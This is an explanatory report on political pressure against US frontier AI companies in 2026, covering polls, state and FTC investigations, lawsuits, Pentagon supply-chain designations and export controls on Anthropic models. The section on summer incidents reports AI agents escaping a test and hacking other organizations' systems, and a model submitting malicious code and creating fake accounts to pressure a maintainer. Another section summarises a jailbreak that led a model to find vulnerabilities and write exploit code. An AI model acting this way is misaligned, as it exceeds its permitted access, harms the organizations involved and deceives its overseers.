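# Political pressure on frontier AI companies and how they try to head off regulation

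## What does it mean for an AI company to head off regulation?

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares. The talks were at a very early stage, and the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The American ones that matter most in this report are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, whose AI division used to be Elon Musk's separate company xAI. In 2025 and 2026, voters, legislators, state officials, courts and the White House put pressure on all of them. The companies responded with lobbying, campaign money, draft bills, safety promises and offers of shares.

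A company heads off regulation when it acts before a law exists so that the law becomes less likely, later or milder. A concession is anything the company gives or promises under political pressure, such as a safety measure, a delay, money, a service or shares. Semafor's *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (2026) suggested that the share offer could improve OpenAI's relations with the administration and head off public blowback against the whole sector. Laws often start with public blowback, so the offer falls within this subject even though it did not target a particular bill.

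Lawsuits against existing laws fall just outside the definition. xAI and the Justice Department both challenged Colorado's 2024 AI Act in court, and in May 2026, before any judge had ruled, the state replaced it with a milder law centered on notices to consumers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports this sequence, which doesn't prove that the suits caused the change. Still, legislators considering similar bills in other states would have noticed that Colorado weakened its law after being sued.

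### Federal preemption

Heading off regulation is different from federal preemption, but the two are easy to confuse, partly because the same news stories mention both. Preemption is the legal rule, based on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, that federal law overrides conflicting state laws. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer written for Congress, divides the doctrine in two. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law. It is implied when courts infer this from the statute's structure and purpose, because federal rules leave no room for state ones, because nobody could obey both, or because the state law obstructs Congress's aims. Congress can protect chosen state laws with a "savings clause".

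Congress can also decide whether a federal rule is a ceiling, which states may not exceed, or a floor, which they may. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. In November 2026, Trahan published a revised outline that would preserve more protective state laws, Broadband Breakfast reported.

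A company can use preemption to head off regulation by backing a weak federal ceiling to get rid of stronger state laws. But preemption can also be part of a strict federal law that the company dislikes. Adkins and colleagues note that supporters of broad preemption usually argue for uniform national rules and the expertise of federal agencies, while opponents want states to be free to experiment and to answer to their own voters. Somebody could hold either view without caring how AI companies fare.

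### Four things a company may want

A company's most ambitious aim is to persuade legislators that no law is needed, often because a voluntary commitment already seems to address the problem. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires the company to make and no regulator is charged with enforcing. The best-known example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the Accord as making self-regulation Washington's official answer to a run of AI safety failures.

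A company may settle for delaying a rule. Delay is valuable in an industry that replaces its products every few months. With an extra year, a company can release another generation of models, sign up customers and sell shares under the old rules. Legislation can also create this delay, as with a bipartisan House draft of June 2026 that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The states would get their power back afterwards, but the industry would have changed greatly by then.

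A company may instead seek a milder rule. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spent weeks in Washington in 2026 urging Congress to fund AI testing instead of requiring companies to get their models approved, according to The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies*. Officials would examine models and learn what they can do under either policy, but only an approval requirement would let them block a model's release.

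Finally, a company may accept even a fairly strict rule if a body it prefers writes it. In early July 2026, Altman proposed a US-led international forum to set AI standards, and Axios pointed out that such a forum might let the government invest in the companies without regulating them so heavily. Other companies might prefer one federal agency to fifty state legislatures, or an industry standards group to either. This aim is the hardest to spot from outside because a law still passes. Anyone who measures corporate influence by counting defeated bills will miss it, and probably much of the delay and softening too.

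### Who can bind a frontier AI company

Congress has the broadest power to regulate frontier models but has so far passed no statute that does so. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that the November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. That makes a federal law more plausible, but President Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

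Federal agencies can do only what existing statutes allow, but old statutes can cover much of what AI companies do. The Federal Trade Commission acts against unfair and deceptive business practices. The Securities and Exchange Commission reviews what a company tells investors before it lists its shares. The Commerce Department controls exports, and in June 2026 the government used export controls on an AI model for the first time, without needing a new AI law. It had previously applied them only to hardware. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were unavailable worldwide for most of that month, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* recounted.

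The President can give orders to federal agencies, but he needs authority from a statute to create a licensing system for private companies. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, formally stays within this limit. It told agencies to set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most capable models, and its text rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, Tech Policy Press reported.

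Critics dispute whether the framework is voluntary in practice. Under pre-release review, the government tests a model before the public can use it. Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*, reports that when Altman went ahead with a release in July 2026, he said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials but did not say which. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary in name only. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. On that account, the company faces real pressure, but the public gets few of the procedures that normally come with it. The President can also apply pressure less visibly through contracts, because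 the federal government buys AI and can attach conditions to its purchases.

States constrain AI companies through legislation and lawsuits. New York and California have passed a series of laws on frontier models, as the law firm Pillsbury noted in its analysis of the June order. State attorneys general can also investigate and sue under consumer protection statutes that don't mention AI, and by July 2026 a coalition of 42 of them was investigating OpenAI, Tom's Hardware reported. The White House has tried to curb state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge them and cut states with "onerous" ones off from certain federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast counted three main federal attempts at preemption by late November 2026 (that order, a White House legislative framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement)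 and noted that none is a statute.

Courts act only when somebody sues, but then they can strike down a state law, stop an agency or make a company pay damages. They may also limit what the other institutions can do, because some of what AI companies produce may count as speech protected by the First Amendment. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, the learned numbers that make a trained model work. They also conclude that restricting the release of openly downloadable models, or access to models over the internet, would be a "prior restraint", a ban on speech before it happens, which American courts rarely allow. If they are right, anyone negotiating a law that required approval before release would know that it faced a serious constitutional challenge.

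The European Union, by contrast, already has a law. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, no earlier law anywhere set out to govern AI as comprehensively as the EU AI Act. The Act applies directly in every member state and includes provisions for general-purpose models, which the European Commission enforces with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An AI company lobbying in Brussels therefore has little chance of avoiding rules altogether, but it can still argue about dates, guidance, amendments and the code of practice that spells out how to comply. The same American companies have to deal with both systems, often with the same model.

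### The companies and what they have at stake

The most immediate stake for OpenAI and Anthropic is the sale of shares. Both had filed confidentially for stock market listings by early July 2026. In late September, Basu reported, a leaked Anthropic prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while Altman said OpenAI would postpone its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. A blocked release or an unexpected law would change what those investors are willing to pay.

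Google and Meta are already listed and earn most of their money from advertising, so neither depends on selling AI models to survive, but politics can still affect their share prices. Smith connects the midterm results with a $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology stocks, including Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. SpaceX sells rocket launches to NASA and the military, which ties it to Washington far more closely than its AI work does. Government contracts matter to the others too. In 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. All five companies need land, electricity and permits for data centres, so they depend on the goodwill of state and local officials who may have no interest in model safety. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in those data centres, also signed the Accord, though it is not a frontier developer.

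These companies sometimes sign the same document, but they also compete with each other, and a rule that burdens all of them may burden a rival more. Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to hand over 5%, but when the news broke, none of Google, Meta or Anthropic had indicated that it would join, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, and he called the Accord only "a start", Basu noted. The companies don't always want less government, either. By June 2026, the White House had moved from a hands-off policy to a proposed system for vetting models, and some in the industry were yearning for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Companies may prefer a written rule they dislike to the risk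 of an official intervening the week before a launch.

### The kinds of response

| Response | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Lobbying | Pays people to persuade legislators and officials directly |
| Election spending | Funds super PACs, political committees that may spend without limit but may not give money to candidates |
| Draft legislation | Writes or endorses the text of a bill it could live with |
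| Voluntary commitments | Promises safety measures in public, with no regulator to enforce them |
| Money and services | Pays for public programmes, or supplies its products cheaply or free |
| Shares | Offers the government an equity stake (part ownership, with or without votes), perhaps through a public wealth fund, a state-owned fund that holds assets for citizens and may pay them dividends |

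Hiring falls under several of these rows. The movement of people between an industry and the public bodies that oversee it is known as the revolving door, and an official who expects to work for a company later may be gentler with it now. Regulatory capture is when an industry's own efforts steer regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's.

None of the six is harmful in itself, and knowing a company's motive doesn't help much in deciding whether its action was harmful. OpenAI presents the 5% offer as a way to give the public a share in the gains from AI. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that it looked more like a "political move" to win favour with the administration. Both could be true. A fund proposed for entirely selfish reasons might pay American households dividends for decades, while a sincere gift might leave the government with a financial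 stake in the next release just when its own testers want to hold that release back.

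## Where does the political pressure on AI companies come from?

Voters, neighbours of data centres, state prosecutors, federal regulators, nonprofits and the companies' own researchers all put pressure on frontier AI companies in 2026, but their powers differ greatly. A town can refuse a building permit and a judge can halt a product, but an unhappy researcher can do little more than resign and talk to reporters. When a company decides what to concede and to whom, it has to consider who can hurt it and how soon.

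### Public opinion

Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,277 American adults online from 17 to 20 September 2026, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). In the survey, 73% worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society. Asked about slowing down AI development, 55% said it would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, while the rest were unsure or didn't answer. When respondents had to choose between developing AI safely and responsibly and staying ahead of the rest of the world, 73% chose safe and responsible development and 23% chose staying ahead.

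In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. The mention of a slowdown matters because hardly anyone opposes safety when a question includes no tradeoff. Given four options on pace, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September poll, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it.

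*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey in which 64% of adults called the pace of AI development in the US too fast, 8% too slow and a quarter about right. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, using a panel it recruits by random sampling. Majorities of both parties said too fast, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Several pollsters got similar answers from differently worded questions, so the result probably doesn't depend on how the question was worded.

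Public concern about AI isn't new. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited or more concerned. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited, and the figure had been between 50% and 52% in each of the three previous years. It had jumped from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's launch, to 52% by the following summer. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of people who expect AI to do more harm than good in their own lives stayed at about 53% between March and September 2026. In the Reuters/Ipsos series, the share who see AI's effect on society as negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, but that could be sampling error.

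Most Americans were already uneasy about AI before 2026, so a sudden turn in public opinion can't explain why the pressure grew so much that year. But they had gained more specific reasons for unease, and politicians and lawyers had more material to use.

Public unease affects a company only when someone with power acts on it, and polls are a poor guide to whether anyone will. Few of their questions measure how much people care about AI compared with other issues, such as inflation. It also isn't obvious which party a worried voter should support. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither to do a good job. Either party could still gain an advantage on the issue, though neither risks much by failing to.

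Companies that hope to head off regulation with voluntary commitments have little public trust to rely on. Only 3% of Quinnipiac's respondents had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none at all. Most respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. A voluntary commitment might still satisfy a senator who was looking for a reason not to legislate.

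### Votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centre construction, by a CNBC count that Political Wire cited in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026), and opponents complained mainly about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

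Residents who force a vote on a data centre probably live in places where data centres are already unpopular, so the results shouldn't be read as a national referendum. A developer that loses in one town can also try another. Still, these votes put much more pressure on companies than a poll does, because a frontier company can survive being unpopular but can't train or run models without buildings and electricity, and every refusal delays it. State or federal officials who had thought of AI as a subject for specialists in Washington could also now see from about 40 local elections that people would turn out to vote against it, or at least against its data centres.

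### The incidents of summer 2026

Over the summer, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Lange noted that neither company knew about it at first. The other company was evidently Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) mentions the Hugging Face hack alongside attempted hacks of US government websites and an OpenAI agent's unauthorized access to an Australian health department site.

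Anthropic also had trouble in July, when its model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, was testing the model with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The institute described the case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and said no harm resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

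On 26 September Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behaviour. The public had known about dozens. The incidents varied in severity, and most of those examined so far were not known to have caused real-world harm. The total therefore overstates the damage and is better evidence of how little outsiders had been able to see.

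Before the summer, legislators worried about AI agents escaping control had to rely mainly on forecasts and laboratory tests, which sceptical colleagues could dismiss. Now they could point to real organizations whose systems an agent had entered. The incidents also weakened the argument that developers are the best people to supervise their own models, since OpenAI had at first missed what its agents were doing. The companies' own position shifted too, and by late September major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. Of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents, 69% said they had followed that news. OpenAI announced that it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had additional safeguards.

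In a Quinnipiac poll, people were more worried about humans using AI to do harm than about autonomous agents doing harm, by 52% to 33%. Safety researchers might have expected a somewhat different result.

Much of what outsiders know about these cases comes from the companies themselves, and disclosure has turned out to be risky. In a court filing against OpenAI, Florida's attorney general cited incidents that the company itself had described. When the next incident happens, a company's lawyers may therefore advise it to say less. This is a fairly good argument for a law that requires companies to report incidents, because disclosure would no longer depend on their lawyers' advice.

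### State attorneys general

The states began with a different problem, the harm that chatbots may do to their users. On 12 June 2026, a coalition of state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s list of the subpoena's subjects, which includes advertising, user engagement and retention, health data, minors and seniors, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

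Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, put the coalition at 42 attorneys general. The Associated Press story, carried by ABC News as *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026), refers only to "several states", and none of the dozen attorneys general the agency emailed had replied by publication. OpenAI said it would respond "constructively" and pointed to its parental tools, its age-prediction system and its ban on advertising aimed at children.

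The subpoena covers subjects typical of state consumer protection law, which generally lets an attorney general demand documents before deciding whether to sue. As far as is publicly known, the coalition has neither sued nor settled. A settlement could impose the same conditions on OpenAI in dozens of states at once, which would be close to a national rule that no legislature had voted on.

Florida went further on its own in June, when its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. The state also alleges negligence and public nuisance, and seeks damages and an end to the practices.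 A separate criminal investigation concerns ChatGPT's conversations with the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has said that it cooperated with the police and that its models repeatedly encouraged people in such cases to seek real-world support.

A federal judge sent the case back to the state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later, on 28 September, Uthmeier asked that court for a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI and Altman from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. A judge can grant a temporary injunction before trial, so Florida could get much of what it wants without first winning the case. There is no public sign of a ruling yet.

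Uthmeier's request for an order about minors is stronger than his request to stop OpenAI from developing new models. Florida says that OpenAI collects personal information from children under 13 without their parents' consent, which would break the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, and that it does too little to keep minors away from ChatGPT. If the state can prove this, an order about minors would be a natural remedy. Stopping the development of new models is much harder to justify under a law about trade practices, since OpenAI hasn't yet sold those models to anyone in Florida. OpenAI might also object on First Amendment grounds, with an argument similar to Mark and Scher's about prior restraint.

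But even a weak request can be awkward to answer. Uthmeier said that if Altman "meant what he said about slowing down", he could join the state's request. OpenAI replied that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves" and that it would work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer. The investigation became public on 30 September, one day after the Accord was signed at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). In mid-October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy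 policies.

On 26 October, the same day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded that the company's executives testify (Curi 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic had warned in its share sale filing that it would probably continue to receive disproportionate government scrutiny. In Curi's reading, the FTC's focus appears to confirm this. But the agency also said that it had sent demands to unnamed people at other AI companies and would send them to more organizations later. It is therefore hard to tell whether Anthropic was singled out or was just among the first to receive demands.

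When the FTC uses its power over unfair or deceptive practices, it usually can't fine a company for a first offence. Instead, it normally negotiates a consent order, which typically lasts 20 years, and seeks fines if the company breaks it. These orders can require major changes to how a business works. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in the design of its models. The investigation was still expanding in late October, and the FTC had not publicly accused either company of breaking the law.

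A company's safety promises can also be used as evidence against it under deception law. If it tells customers that a model is safe, or that it follows certain precautions, and this is false in a way that matters to them, the statement itself may be illegal. A voluntary commitment can therefore gain some legal force without anyone intending it. Companies may respond by keeping their promises or by making vaguer ones.

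### The nonprofits' lawsuit

On 12 November, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They are suing under California's law on unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit is a few weeks old, and no court has tested it.

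The private lawsuit against five AI companies looks like the weakest of the legal actions, at least as a way of stopping anything. An attorney general can sue on behalf of the public, but since 2004 California's Unfair Competition Law has required private plaintiffs to show that they themselves lost money or property. A group that fears a future catastrophe may struggle to do that. A judge might also doubt that a state trial court should decide how fast the companies develop AI.

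But the suit covers all five companies at once, which none of the government actions described above clearly does. If it survives early motions to dismiss, the plaintiffs could demand the companies' internal documents about risks, which might be more useful to legislators than the suit is to the plaintiffs.

### Employees and outside critics

In early September a researcher at Anthropic publicly quit because he was concerned that AI could be on a path to wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, said the chance of this happening within the next decade was more than 10%, Lange reported. Nobody can check Hubinger's estimate, but it carries political weight because of his job. A company can dismiss an activist as ill informed more easily than it can dismiss one of its own scientists. Employees can also supply evidence that outsiders need. Florida's claim that OpenAI suppressed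 internal warnings, for example, would be difficult to prove without documents or witnesses from inside the company.

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organizers also cited the company's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories included the AI pioneer Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. By 24 November the organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures.

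The statement has no legal force, so it can only work by changing what employees, customers and investors think. Anthropic has more to lose from that than its rivals do, because it recruits staff and attracts customers partly through its reputation for caution, and it was about to sell shares. This may explain why the statement is aimed at the company whose chief executive has argued most prominently for slowing down.

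When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, critics could accuse it of breaking a promise only because it had made one. Rival companies might conclude that they should keep their commitments, or that they should avoid making any.

### Conflicting demands

All these people are dissatisfied with the same few companies, but they want different things. Some are worried about jobs. Pew found in June that 71% of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, 53% feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work (Reuters, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, 2026). Better safety testing does nothing for these people and could even make things worse for them, because employers will hand more work to a model they can rely on.

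Electricity costs cause a similar conflict. A company can offer to cover a town's higher power costs, and some residents may then drop their opposition. If the data centre goes ahead and the company trains larger models there, anyone who wanted to slow AI development is worse off than before. Keeping minors off ChatGPT would also meet only one kind of demand. It would satisfy one of Florida's, but it wouldn't stop an agent from breaking into a health department's website.

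Staying ahead of China may be the hardest demand to reconcile with the others. Only 23% of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents put staying ahead of other countries above safety. But President Trump backs fast development, and his administration can restrict particular models, as it did with Anthropic's in June. A company that slowed down to please the majority could get into trouble with the White House. Many voters also want both safety and innovation. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans said that keeping AI under human control and promoting innovation should each be high priorities for the government. The two groups differed more on environmental harm and competition with other countries.

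A single concession may do little to reduce political pressure. In September, OpenAI had already announced its pause in training, about as large a concession as a developer can make, when Florida asked for the injunction. Uthmeier wanted safeguards from somebody other than OpenAI, which could end a voluntary pause whenever it judged its own safeguards good enough. The FTC also continued its investigation after both companies had signed the Accord. Still, the pressure might have been heavier without these concessions.

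People who sign the same statement can want opposite things. The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. If Anthropic stopped training new models, it would satisfy some of them and anger the others.

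## How can the executive branch press a company without a new law?

Federal agencies have many powers that Congress created without AI in mind, including the power to keep weapons technology away from hostile armies and the power to keep suspect parts out of military computers. In 2026 the Trump administration used both against Anthropic. It also got OpenAI to change the launch of a model by asking, without using any formal power.

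### Military contracts and supply-chain labels

A federal agency can press a company by being its customer. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but kept contractual bans on two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and demanded that Anthropic accept such a term by the 27th. Anthropic refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion. The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either of the purposes Anthropic objected to, as NTD's *Federal Appeals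 Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* notes, so the two sides seem to have disagreed mainly about who should decide how Claude could be used. Hegseth had a reasonable argument, since no military wants a supplier to decide in the middle of a war what its software will do. But the Pentagon also had agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI, so it could have ended Anthropic's contract and bought from them.

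On 3 March, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, describes both. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers Defense Department purchases. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both deal with threats such as a supplier hiding malicious code in a product. The legal blog Notice & Comment called the 2018 law "rarely used" and contrasted Hegseth's choice with winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

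The label does more damage than a cancelled contract. It stops defence contractors from using Anthropic's models in their work for the department, MeriTalk reported, so the company also loses business from firms that had no dispute with it. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, which reached opposite results. A federal judge in California blocked the § 3252 designation on 26 March, and the government appealed within a week, according to a court brief by Anthropic (2026). In late August the judge ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and had denied it a fair process. She didn't believe that officials feared sabotage, because they had kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic right after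 labelling it a risk and had talked of using the Defense Production Act, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. Axios expected another appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the 2018 law and in April refused to suspend the label while the case went on. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during a war. On 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorized tasks (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering further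 review.

That ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, even though another court had found the parallel designation illegal. The 180 days had run out in early September, about three weeks before the appeals court ruled. Anthropic established that officials may not punish a company for its opinions, which could protect other companies later. But it still lost the customer, and any company considering refusing a similar demand will notice.

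### Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before sensitive goods, software or technology go abroad. The department usually does this by publishing lists, but it can also send one company a private "is informed" letter saying that a particular product now needs a licence. The controls can also apply inside the United States, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national there counts as a "deemed export".

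On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026). Anthropic didn't mention such a request in its timeline.

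Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code to exploit a vulnerability. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) reported that the government learned of the Amazon report and that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, apparently helped trigger what followed.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The rule took effect immediately and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models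 for everyone. The Commerce Department had therefore used a power over exports to take a product away from Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Anthropic's business customers could also have compliance problems if their own software passed requests from foreign employees to a controlled model.

Officials gave different reasons for the controls. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable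 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The differences matter because Anthropic could fix a jailbreak but had no way to secure the government's systems itself.

Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report and found that weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, could find them too. Every model it tried could write the exploit. If that's right, blocking Fable 5 did nothing to keep these capabilities from the Chinese military. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but it named the models, and anyone with the report could repeat the test. Officials may also have worried less about those vulnerabilities than about what the jailbreak implied, because only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the capabilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic itself described Mythos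 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost daily, Reuters reported. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter headed *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). One was Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act. They asked what evidence there was of a military intelligence risk and whether unrestricted models had the same capability. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency review and public notice that the statute requires for controls on emerging technologies, and who would decide when to restore access.

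On 26 June, the date by which the four had asked for answers, Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5 for a list of organizations. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, after almost three weeks. Mythos 5 returned only to some American organizations. Anthropic no longer needed a licence, but said it was still coordinating with the government about wider access.

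### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look actively for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He added that Commerce could bring the controls back, according to DW, citing Reuters. Nobody has published the protocols. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that Lutnick's earlier letter mentioned a commitment on "protocols and standards and releases" without elaborating.

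*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a longer list of Anthropic's commitments. The company will give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and its engineers will work alongside the testers. It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and show them its threat reports before publication. It will set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and provide "a significant compute allocation" for the government's own testing. It will also work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry. Anthropic said that some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so not all of it can be a concession made to get the controls lifted.

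The company also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. If weaker models really can do the same things, the classifier inconvenienced programmers for only a small direct gain in security. The early access is probably much more useful to the government, because it applies to models that Anthropic hasn't built yet.

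### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the government pressed Anthropic, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

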